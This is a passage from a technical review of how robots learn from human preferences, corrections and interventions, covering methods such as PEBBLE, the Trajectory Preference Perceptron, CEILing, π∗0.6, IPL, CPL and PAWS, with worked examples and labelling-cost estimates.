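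They also changed the tasks so that attempts no longer ended early, which removed a hidden source of information. Many simulators end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the machine can learn from this that falling matters before anyone has compared two clips. The change also avoids the problem that Knox and colleagues described, where adding a constant to the reward at every step can make a robot delay finishing.

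| Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

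In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as those of a simulated judge with access to the true reward to just as useful. On one task they were more useful, because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be good guidance. Each task was run only once with human answers, so small differences mean little.

Contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which may also have helped the method because this wording pushes people towards judging by summed reward, as the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested this kind of wording.

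Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in its earlier experiments, but used less than 10 times as much human time, because people can judge a clip much faster than a whole run.

### Giving people something worth judging

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so it is hard to say which of two clips shows better behaviour. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the robot practise before anyone is asked to compare clips. During this phase, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, with unfamiliarity measured by the distance from each state to its near neighbours among the states already visited. After 10,000 steps of practice, the clips show a wider range of behaviour and the first answers are more informative.

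PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, which is safe when the reward keeps changing but wastes data. PEBBLE stores everything the robot has done and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward network changes. With 1,400 labels from a simulated judge, it matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own results with the true reward, even with as many labels or more.

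PEBBLE learned a backflip from 50 human answers, compared with 900 in a 2017 experiment. In both experiments the researchers gave the answers themselves, and neither tried to find the smallest number that would work, so these figures do not prove an 18-fold reduction.

Later methods get more training data from each human answer. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes one in which the reward model labels extra pairs itself when it is confident of the answer. The method also crops labelled clips to create more training examples, on the assumption that a small cut doesn't change which clip is better.

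### Which pairs to ask about

A comparison provides at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021, *APReL*), and less if the answer is predictable. A question with a 95% chance of one answer yields at most 0.29 bits. Pairs where the predicted chance is close to 50% therefore seem the natural ones to ask about, but such a prediction can arise in two ways.

Suppose we fit three reward networks to the same answers, each starting from different random settings. For one pair of clips, all three give a 50% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. For another pair, they give 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50% both times. All three networks rate the first two clips as about equally good, so the person's answer won't help us tell which network is right. An answer about the second pair will count against either the 10% or the 90% prediction. The expected information about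 the reward is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the second.

The common selection rules differ in how they handle this:

- *Entropy* picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50%, so it can't separate these two cases.
- *Disagreement* picks the pairs on which several reward networks differ most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, with three networks and ten candidate pairs for every pair shown.
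- *Mutual information* picks the pairs with the highest expected information about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues report that it also produces questions that people find easier, whereas an older rule, volume removal, often shows people two nearly identical trajectories.
- *Regret* and *Thompson sampling* look for the best behaviour instead of an accurate reward. APRIL's rule has the same aim.

The last group makes sense if the robot will always do the same job in the same place. If it might encounter the blocked table, people also need to answer questions about mediocre behaviour.

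If a batch consists of the ten pairs that are most informative individually, they are often almost the same question, and one answer makes the rest redundant. One remedy in *APReL* starts with a larger pool of informative questions, finds the two that are most alike, drops the less informative one and repeats until the batch is small enough.

The measured benefits are uneven. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement made some tasks worse than asking at random. In Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE experiments, selection helped a four-legged robot but made no difference for two simpler ones. *B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark, compared more selection rules, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that disagreement most reliably gave the best policies. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable default, but asking a few questions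 at random is an easy way to check that it is helping.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two methods from 2026 with larger reported gains. For each pair of clips, three networks predict the chance that one clip wins. The method adds the average of these predictions to their spread and asks about the pairs with the highest totals. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate over the course of training was 76% with this rule and 69% without it. The gain may not come from more informative answers, because the rule can favour questions whose answers are already clear. If all three networks give a clip a 95% chance, the spread is zero and the total is 0.95, which is higher than the total for predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%. The rule may instead work mainly by drawing attention to good behaviour.

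Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, look for features that a person's earlier teaching covered badly, choose questions that target those features and tell the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The method needs some earlier teaching to examine.

### How long a clip should be

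Christiano and colleagues found that people need a moment to understand any clip, however short, and that after that the time to judge it grows roughly in line with its length. They chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way, about 1.5 seconds for the robotics tasks. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips.

Recent experiments use similar or longer segments, such as 50 steps in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) and 64 in *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026). Longer segments make it harder to tell which steps were good, because an answer constrains only the segment's total score. A total of 3 could come from one excellent step or three decent ones, but the policy usually learns from the score of each step.

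Taranovic and colleagues fitted scores to 500 comparisons of 64-step segments. Policies trained on the scores of single steps succeeded in 63% to 67% of attempts, depending on the type of network, while those trained on the totals for whole segments succeeded in 78%. The training data came from policies of different skill, so the steps within a segment tended to be equally good or bad. The totals would be less helpful for segments that mix good and bad steps.

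A clip also has to be long enough to show the quality that matters. Two seconds can show whether a robot is falling over, but not whether a swarm that takes ten minutes to gather is making progress. Comparisons of the swarm may have to use whole runs.

### Real people and simulated judges

Most published label counts come from simulated judges. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that robotics research on human preferences mostly uses a known reward to generate the preferences, because hiring people is expensive. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges with human failings. Some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, some chose at random more often when the clips were close, and some gave more weight to the end of a clip.

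PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both learned well from judges who made no errors, but often performed poorly when judges could make mistakes. On the hardest task, judges who could call two clips equal, or skip a pair when neither was good, were more useful than a perfect judge who always had to choose. Adding these two options to a labelling tool takes almost no work.

Taranovic and colleagues did test people, with ten volunteers who each made 50 comparisons for two simulated tasks. The table compares policies learned from preferences with policies trained by behavioural cloning on all the recorded behaviour, good and bad. Its ranges cover two types of network.

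| Judge and task | Labels | Learning from preferences | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge, average of ten tasks | 50 | 51–52% success | 46% |
| Simulated judge, average of ten tasks | 500 | 78% | 57% |
| People, opening a door | 50 | 82–86% | 74% |
| People, pressing a button | 50 | 56–57% | 45% |

Fifty labels helped in every row, but with the simulated judge they added about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 for 500 labels. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results from as few as ten questions on tasks from the same benchmark.

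These low figures don't apply to the swarm. Both methods learn from a fixed collection of existing behaviour, and in the *PAWS* experiments a quarter of that behaviour came from a policy that already succeeded in at least 80% of attempts. The labels only had to identify the good behaviour. If nobody can do the task, the collection may contain no good behaviour, and the robot has to discover it during training. PEBBLE's 400 to 1,400 labels are a more realistic guide for that case.

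### A labelling budget

Suppose a team wants to train the cup robot from scratch in a simulator. It plans on 700 labels to fit the reward and 100 more to check it, and expects people to skip one question in ten, so it needs 800 / 0.9 = 889 questions. At 5 seconds each, the slow end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for short clips, answering them takes 74 minutes.

Labeling takes longer when people make mistakes or watch longer clips. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the team needs about 1.9 times as many training labels for the same information. If people watch two complete 20-second carries side by side and take 3 seconds to decide, each question takes 23 seconds.

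| Plan | Questions | Human time | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips, reliable answers | 889 | 1.2 hours | $25 |
| Short clips, one answer in ten wrong | 1,576 | 2.2 hours | $44 |
| Complete carries, reliable answers | 889 | 5.7 hours | $114 |

The second row is optimistic, because the *B-Pref* results suggest that current algorithms perform poorly when some answers are wrong. The third may be pessimistic, because a complete carry shows more than a short clip, so the team might need fewer answers.

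Comparing kinds of feedback by the minutes they take is better than comparing them by the number of questions. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared preferences with simpler labels that take less time to give. The researchers measured the time per question and plotted performance against minutes of human work. The preference methods were still clearly ahead after 20 minutes.

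The team also has to divide the questions into rounds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used a vision-language model as the judge and found that 5 labels per round gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 worked about equally well. With 20 per round, the 700 training labels would last 35 rounds.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. With a real robot, labelling may not be the main expense because of the running time. The *UBP2* experiments ran for a million steps per task, which at 20 steps a second would take a robot 14 hours of continuous motion, not counting the time needed to refill the cup or mop the table between attempts.

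With a real swarm and no simulator, the number of runs matters more than the number of labels. Fifteen runs of ten minutes take two and a half hours. If APRIL needed ten times as many judgements for a swarm as it did for mountain car, the robots would have to run for 25 hours, with a person watching throughout.

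## Teaching by correcting the robot's proposed motions

Someone who sees a robot arm carry a cup over a laptop can often correct the motion by pushing the arm a little to one side, rather than just rating it as bad. In *coactive feedback*, the robot proposes a trajectory, the person improves it slightly, and the algorithm learns from the difference. The person doesn't have to demonstrate the best trajectory or even know what it is.

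*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) brought this idea to robot arms, and *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended it to a second robot and to household tasks. Both papers came before neural networks became dominant in robot control, but designers of newer methods still have to decide how much to infer from a correction.

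### Why seven joints are hard to demonstrate on

Describing a cup's pose takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The two robots in these experiments, Baxter and PR2, have seven joints in each arm, so they can usually hold a cup in the same pose with many different elbow positions. Some of these positions are bad. For example, the arm may be too contorted to pour afterwards.

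A demonstrator has to get the whole arm right at every moment, not just the hand, and keep the motion consistent over time. A ten-second carrying motion by a seven-joint arm, recorded 20 times a second, contains 1,400 joint angles. Jain and colleagues compare correcting a robot's proposed motion to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but most can click on a result that is better than the top one.

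### Three ways to improve a proposal

A planner first samples collision-free trajectories, and the algorithm ranks them by its current estimate of what the person likes. The person watches the top one in a simulator before the real arm moves, because early proposals can be bad enough to swing a knife past somebody. They can then respond in three ways:

- *Re-ranking.* The person watches the other trajectories in order of score and clicks on the first one that beats the top one.
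- *Moving a waypoint by hand.* When someone holds Baxter's wrist, its motors cancel the weight of the arm. The person can then push the arm from a bad intermediate position to a better one.
- *Moving a waypoint on screen.* PR2 has no such mode, so the person drags a marker in a three-dimensional view.

Re-ranking is an ordinary comparison, and it only works if the planner has found a better path. If every sampled path passes over the laptop, re-ranking can't fix that, but moving a waypoint creates a path that the planner did not offer.

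### The Trajectory Preference Perceptron

The algorithm of Jain and colleagues, the *Trajectory Preference Perceptron*, gives each trajectory y in a situation x a score:

s(x, y) = w_O · φ_O(x, y) + w_E · φ_E(x, y)

Each φ is a list of features, and each w is a list of weights to learn. The features in φ_O describe the objects near the path. Every object has yes-or-no properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. When a waypoint is close to or above an object, the algorithm records the distance in three directions and whether the object is directly below. It keeps separate weights for each pair of properties, so it can learn that liquids should stay away from electronics and apply this to a new phone. Six properties give 6 × 6 pairs with four weights each, for a total of 144 weights.

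Of the 75 features in φ_E, 27 describe the positions of the wrist and elbow, 28 describe how the carried object tilts and shakes, and 20 describe its distance from the goal and from nearby surfaces. Some of them, such as the largest tilt, describe the whole motion, so the score is not a sum of rewards for single steps. The robot uses the score only to rank the planner's paths and needs no reinforcement learning.

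All weights start at zero. If the person improves the proposal y to ȳ, the update is

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

Suppose there are only two features, the share of waypoints above the laptop and the length of the path in metres. The robot proposes a straight path with features (0.6, 1.0). The person moves one waypoint, which changes the features to (0.2, 1.2). The new weights are (0.2 − 0.6, 1.2 − 1.0) = (−0.4, 0.2).

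| Path | Share above laptop | Length | Score after one correction | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| The person's correction | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Around the laptop | 0 | 1.4 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| A long loop | 0 | 1.8 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

Two paths now score higher than the one the person showed, and both avoid the laptop completely. But the update also gave length a positive weight, although the person only tolerated the extra distance, so the robot proposes the long loop next. The person shortens it to the path around the laptop. This correction adds (0, −0.4) to the weights, which gives that path the highest score. The first correction had wrongly taught the robot to prefer longer paths, and the mistake became visible because the robot acted on it in its next proposal.

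### How much a correction has to improve

Jain and colleagues call feedback *α-informative* if, on average, it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best trajectory. Write s* for the person's true score, y_t for the proposal in round t, ȳ_t for the correction and y*_t for the best trajectory. The condition is

E[s*(x_t, ȳ_t)] ≥ s*(x_t, y_t) + α [s*(x_t, y*_t) − s*(x_t, y_t)] − ξ_t.

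If a proposal has a true score of 4, the best possible score is 10, and α is 0.25, then the correction must score at least 5.5 on average. An α of 1 means that the person always shows an optimal trajectory. The slack ξ_t is the amount by which a correction falls short of the condition, so it allows for people who sometimes make the trajectory worse.

The guarantee is about regret, which here means how far the robot's proposals fall short of the best trajectories, averaged over T rounds. The expected regret is at most

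2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / (αT)) Σ ξ_t,

where C is the largest possible length of the feature vector, ‖w*‖ is the length of the person's true weight vector, and the sum runs over the T rounds.

To see where the first term comes from, suppose that ξ_t is always zero. Each correction raises w* · w by exactly as much as it improves the true score. The robot proposes the path that scores highest under the current weights, so the correction scores no higher under them, and the update adds at most (2C)² to the squared length of w. After T rounds, w has length at most 2C√T, so the improvements in true score add up to at most 2C‖w*‖√T. The robot's total shortfall is at most 1/α times that sum, and dividing by T bounds the average shortfall.

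One step of this proof can fail in practice, because a path that the person shapes by hand may not be among the planner's samples and could already score higher than the proposal.

The bound shrinks as 1/√T, which Jain and colleagues point out is the same rate as for methods that learn from optimal demonstrations. But with α = 0.25 the bound is four times as large as with α = 1, so it takes 16 times as many rounds to reach the same value. Persistent bias does not average out over the rounds. If ξ_t is always 0.5 and α is 0.25, the second term stays at 2.

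The bound also provides little evidence that learning is fast. If C and ‖w*‖ are both 1, scores lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2. With α = 0.25, the first term is 8/√T, which drops below 2 only after 16 rounds. The evidence that a few corrections are enough comes from the experiments.

The algorithm can have low regret without finding the true weights. If every electronic object so far has also been fragile, the corrections can't show which property the person minds. The guarantee is only that the robot's proposals will get better on average, provided that the true score is a weighted sum of the listed features.

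### Results at the checkout and in the household

The experiments covered 16 grocery checkout tasks on Baxter and 35 household tasks on PR2, such as moving eggs, pouring water and carrying a knife near a person. For evaluation only, experts rated 1,300 grocery and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The table shows nDCG@1, the rating of the robot's top choice divided by the best rating available. A score of 0.89 corresponds to choosing a trajectory rated 4.45 when the best is rated 5. The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting without any training.

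| Method | Grocery | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with some hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum-margin method | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Jain and colleagues had no expert trajectories for the maximum-margin method, an online version of the one by Ratliff and colleagues, so they gave it the corrections and let it treat each one as optimal. If a person moves the path to the edge of the laptop and later moves it further away, the method treats both paths as optimal, even though they contradict each other. Its low scores show that treating small improvements as optimal hurts performance. Neither method received true demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show whether corrections are better than demonstrations.

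The Perceptron also relied on the researchers, who designed the features, supplied the properties of every object and assumed complete knowledge of the surroundings. A robot in a home would first have to recognise those properties itself, such as that a laptop is electronic. In the 2013 experiments, any single group of features gave a score between 0.75 and 0.86 on the grocery tasks, so the method did not depend on one lucky choice of features.

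Corrections on one task helped the robot with others. When the object or the surroundings changed, a robot trained on similar tasks did better at first, although an untrained one caught up after enough feedback. Jain and colleagues also trained a ranking method on the experts' ratings, which would be impractical to collect for real use. The ranking method, which could not learn from corrections, did better on new tasks at first, but the Perceptron overtook it after about five corrections.

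Seven people outside the research team then trained the real robots, five on Baxter and two on PR2. Each worked through ten tasks and gave feedback until they were satisfied. The Baxter users needed about three re-rankings and two waypoint corrections per task, and spent an average of 5.5 minutes on each. They relied more on moving waypoints as the tasks got harder. There are no times for PR2. People found its joints difficult to adjust on screen, and both PR2 users already knew the software.

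The Baxter users rated the motions they had taught 3.8 out of 5 on average, and those taught by others 3.6. Two of the five preferred the other users' results to their own. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that one set of weights might suit most customers. The study didn't ask anyone to demonstrate the same tasks, so it did not measure how much effort corrections save compared with demonstrations.

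### Taking over from a learned policy

Many robot policies are now neural networks that turn camera images into motor commands. These policies have no list of features to reweight and no planner that produces ranked alternatives. People usually correct them by *intervention*, which means taking control while the robot is working and giving it back once the problem is over.

Interventions give the policy examples to copy in states that the demonstrations never reached. DAgger (2011) runs the policy, collects an expert's actions for the states it reaches, and adds them to the training data. In a 2019 version, HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to step in. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this approach for a robot that folds clothes. The operator takes over when the robot reaches an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state and returns it to one from which it can continue.

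This takes more effort than moving a waypoint, because the person has to steer the robot in real time. But *Pixel-UMI* (2026) notes that correcting a policy that is already roughly right is easier than steering the robot through the whole task. Its demonstrations came from people using a sensor device that recorded their movements but not the commands a robot would need. Corrections on the robot helped fill this gap for difficult jobs such as folding a box and hanging up a jacket.

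Sometimes the person can see that something is wrong but can't fix it, as when the robot has knocked the object off the table. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, therefore combined corrections with a button that marks behaviour as bad. Their method, CEILing, trains the policy to imitate every action with one of three weights:

- Actions that the person leaves alone have a weight of 1.
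- Actions that the person marks as bad have a weight of 0, so the policy doesn't learn from them.
- Corrected actions have a weight equal to the ratio of uncorrected to corrected actions in the data. If people correct one action in five, the weight is 4, and the two groups count equally.

Twelve people with little practice used the method on a simulated seven-joint arm, and the researchers also tested it on a real one. All the interactive methods started from ten demonstrations. The table gives success rates averaged over four simulated tasks and four different real ones.

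| Method | What the policy learns from | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 100 demonstrations | 75% | 61% |
| Good-or-bad labels only | Actions marked as good | 49% | Not tested |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections only | 73% | 77% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Corrections and all other actions | 85% | 83% |
| CEILing | Corrections and other actions not marked as bad | 92% | 89% |

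In the simulated tasks, CEILing users corrected between 14% and 21% of the robot's steps, and each session took about 20 minutes. The largest gain over HG-DAgger came from keeping actions that the person did not correct, which suggests that the absence of a correction is also useful feedback. The bad-behaviour button added less and helped the less skilled users most. On the real arm, CEILing's lead over Intervention Weighted Regression ranged from 0 to 12 percentage points, and each figure came from a single training run.

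### Corrections alongside practice

An intervention shows the robot how to recover from mistakes, but it can't easily make the robot faster. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) explains that taking over interrupts the motion, even experts don't correct consistently, and people find it hard to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Once a T-shirt-folding policy was nearly as fast as the human operators, they had trouble correcting it at all.

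π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Physical Intelligence, the company that built it, describes the training method, Recap, as demonstrations followed by coaching and then practice. In each round:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator steps in during some attempts, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
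2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The software uses these predictions to label each action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is later at work, the input is always "positive".

For example, suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so its *advantage* is 20. If the second prediction is 320 instead, the advantage is −70. The threshold for a positive label is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own actions get one.

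Corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This resembles the assumption that hurt the maximum-margin method, but it is weaker because the label only places a correction among the better actions, and the policy can still learn faster ways to do the task from its own successes. The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and leaves a better rule for future work.

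| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes, each of two rounds | 600 | 360 | Successes per hour doubled after the second round |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds | 300 | 0 | Successes per hour rose by 50% |

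The baseline for these comparisons was the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final policy succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the corrections. The T-shirt row shows that practice alone can speed up a policy that already works. In a separate comparison on the same task, Amin and colleagues found that using demonstrations and corrections without practice did worse than using all three. They report that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, but they did not remove only the corrections from the espresso or box data.

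Another experiment aimed to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds. According to the main text, this result came from practice without any interventions, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment. The result is therefore poor evidence that practice alone can remove a specific mistake.

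### Correcting a motion before the robot makes it

When an operator steps in only after a mistake, much of what they record is recovery movements. A policy trained on many such recordings may start to make these movements when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* by showing the operator the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion through a headset, as coloured trails drawn in the real workspace. As with the simulator previews on Baxter and PR2, the operator can reject a motion before it happens.

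While the operator is in control, the policy still produces a new plan every half second, but the robot does not carry it out. The software pairs each rejected plan with the motion the robot actually made over the next 1.5 seconds from the same position. A three-second takeover can yield about five pairs. Training then makes the policy imitate the executed motion more closely than the rejected plan, while the policy continues to learn from the original demonstrations. As in the Perceptron, training assumes only that a correction is better than the plan it replaced, not that it is the best possible motion.

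Jiang and colleagues compared this method with HG-DAgger on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot, using five attempts with corrections in each condition. The method's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, with one type of policy, and 76.9%, compared with 57.8%, with a larger pretrained one. These differences combine the effects of earlier corrections and a different training objective. Separately, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones.

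Some of the pairs are wrong, because the software assumes the operator rejects every plan shown during a takeover except the last. An operator who keeps control for a second too long will mark good plans as bad. In the cup task, the policy might already have planned a safe way around the laptop while the operator was still steering, and training would then push it away from that plan.

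## Training a policy from preferences without a separate reward model

Jiang and colleagues train a policy on pairs of motions without fitting a reward, and a team can do the same with ordinary comparisons between clips. The more common approach first fits a reward network to the comparisons, then uses that network to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

When a reward network is trained first, its errors distort the critic, a network that estimates Q values, and the critic's errors then distort the policy. The team must also choose the size of the reward network and decide when to stop training it, which takes held-out comparisons to judge well. Training the policy directly from preferences removes these decisions.

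Training without a separate reward model also removes a way to score recordings that nobody has compared and the robot's own attempts during practice. A separate reward can also be used to train a new policy when the surroundings change. Suppose the robot moves to a table where cups near the edge topple twice as often. A team that has learned the rewards for upright and toppled cups can rerun reinforcement learning with the new odds, whereas a team with only a policy has a robot that sets cups down near the edge as often as before.

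### Inverse Preference Learning

The first of the two main direct methods for robots starts from the Bellman equation, which connects the Q value of an action to its reward. For a policy π,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state if the robot keeps following π. Reinforcement learning normally starts with the reward and looks for Q. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, rearranged the equation to go the other way:

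r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

V is the average of Q over the policy's own actions, so for a fixed policy and known dynamics, Q functions and rewards correspond one-to-one. Learning Q therefore also determines the reward, without a second network.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) uses this to train Q on comparisons:

1. For each step of the two clips, calculate the reward that the current Q implies.
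2. Add up these rewards and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Adjust Q to make the person's answer more probable.
4. Update V and the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

Suppose each clip lasts one step and γ is 0.9. In clip A the arm starts to go around the laptop, and in clip B it swings over the keyboard and ends up closer to the destination.

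| Clip | Q of the action | V of the next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: around the laptop | 6 | 6 | 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6 |
| B: over the keyboard | 7 | 8 | 7 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.2 |

The predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%, even though B has the higher Q value. B's value comes from the good position it leads to, but the formula counts only the reward inside the clip. If the person picks B, training raises the Q value of B's action and lowers the Q value of A's.

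The fourth step is necessary because the rearranged equation holds for any policy, so Q could be consistent with every answer while the robot still behaved badly.

Another difficulty is that adding a constant to every reward does not change the predicted preferences between equally long clips. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 2 to every reward raises every Q value by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so Q can grow during training without fitting the comparisons any worse. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the squares of the implied rewards to keep the rewards near zero. Without the penalty, a simulated hopping robot's score fell from 74 to 10, and the success rate at moving a can fell from 58% to 14%.

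"Inverse Preference Learning: Preference-based RL without a Reward Function" proves that inverse preference learning (IPL) converges to the best policy for the reward that minimizes the sum of its misfit to the preferences and a penalty on its values. The proof assumes that the penalty leaves only one such reward and that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges. A two-stage method, which learns a reward and then trains a policy on it, would aim for the same reward if it used the same penalty.

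### Contrastive Preference Learning

IPL still needs reinforcement learning and assumes that people judge clips by summed reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by starting from the regret model of preference. It writes the model in terms of an action's *advantage*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the action's regret with the sign reversed.

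For a policy that maximises return plus an entropy bonus, there is a simple relation between the advantage and the probability of each action:

π*(a in state s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), so A*(s, a) = α log π*(a in state s).

The number α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Since the regret model scores a clip by its discounted advantages, the policy's own log-probabilities can take their place:

score of a clip = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ in state sₜ).

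Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) puts the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the person's answers. This is supervised learning, with no reward network, critic or trial and error.

For example, take two clips of two steps each that begin at the same point beside the laptop. Clip A goes around it and clip B passes over it. The discount factor is 0.9 and α is 1. Before training, the policy gives these probabilities to the actions in the clips:

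| Clip | First action | Second action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: around the laptop | 0.5 | 0.5 | ln 0.5 + 0.9 × ln 0.5 = −1.32 |
| B: over the laptop | 0.4 | 0.8 | ln 0.4 + 0.9 × ln 0.8 = −1.12 |

The policy predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.20)), or 45%, that the person will prefer A. The person does prefer A, so the misfit is 0.80. Suppose training changes the probabilities of the two first actions to 0.8 and 0.1, making the robot much more likely to go around. The scores become −0.85 and −2.50, the predicted probability rises to 84%, and the misfit falls to 0.17.

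Training could also have reduced the misfit by raising the probability of A's second action, because the answer applies only to the whole clip.

### How the direct methods compared in 2023

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight sets of recordings, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. They counted IPL as equal to or better than their own two-stage baseline on six of the eight, treating small differences as ties. Averaged across all eight, IPL scored 79 and the baseline 84, with most of the gap coming from one set. IPL had a clearer advantage in consistency, with an average standard deviation across repeated training runs of about 5 points, compared with 8 for the baseline.

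Such comparisons can depend heavily on how the baseline is implemented. On one hopping task, another group's earlier implementation of the same two-stage method scored 12. Hejna and Sadigh's version scored 70, which they attribute to careful tuning of the reward network and training on random sub-sections of the clips. The gap between these two implementations is far larger than the gap between IPL and the baseline.

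The CPL experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks and simulated preferences generated from the regret model. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat a two-stage method called P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions. When it received camera images, the two methods performed about equally well. CPL was smaller and faster to train, however, with 2.1 million parameters against P-IQL's 9.6 million and a training time of 10.2 hours against 16.5.

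CPL's lead was larger when the judge ranked all 2,500 clips in a dataset, which yields about 3.1 million pairs. Sorting that many clips would take a person at least about 25,000 comparisons, or about 34 hours at five seconds each.

Hejna and colleagues also tried CPL with real human answers about two simulated walking and hopping robots. Higher scores are better.

| Recordings | Human comparisons | P-IQL | CPL |
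|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 100 | 100 | 109 |
| Walker, from early training | 500 | 72 | 48 |
| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 100 | 89 | 109 |
| Hopper, from early training | 500 | 60 | 72 |

They suspect that the result in the second row was poor because one person had labelled those clips by a fixed set of rules, which may not follow the regret model. Because they had so few answers, they first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. So with realistic amounts of human data, the method did use a separate model of the person's preferences, although that model did not score single steps.

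### PAWS and other results from 2026

Taranovic and colleagues tested these methods again with far fewer comparisons. Their own method, Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments (PAWS), fits an advantage network to the comparisons and then trains the policy without reinforcement learning. It weights each recorded segment by exp(A/η), where A is the segment's total advantage, and the policy learns to imitate all the segments in proportion to their weights.

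The number η controls how selective this is. Suppose three segments have advantages of 2, 1 and 0. With η = 1, their weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the best segment dominates. Taranovic and colleagues measure this by the effective number of samples,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is 2.0 here. With η = 5 the weights are 1.5, 1.2 and 1, and the effective number is 2.9, close to plain behavioural cloning. The user chooses the effective number as a share of the data, and the software finds the matching η. In tests on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, while 50 comparisons called for a larger share.

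The table shows average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

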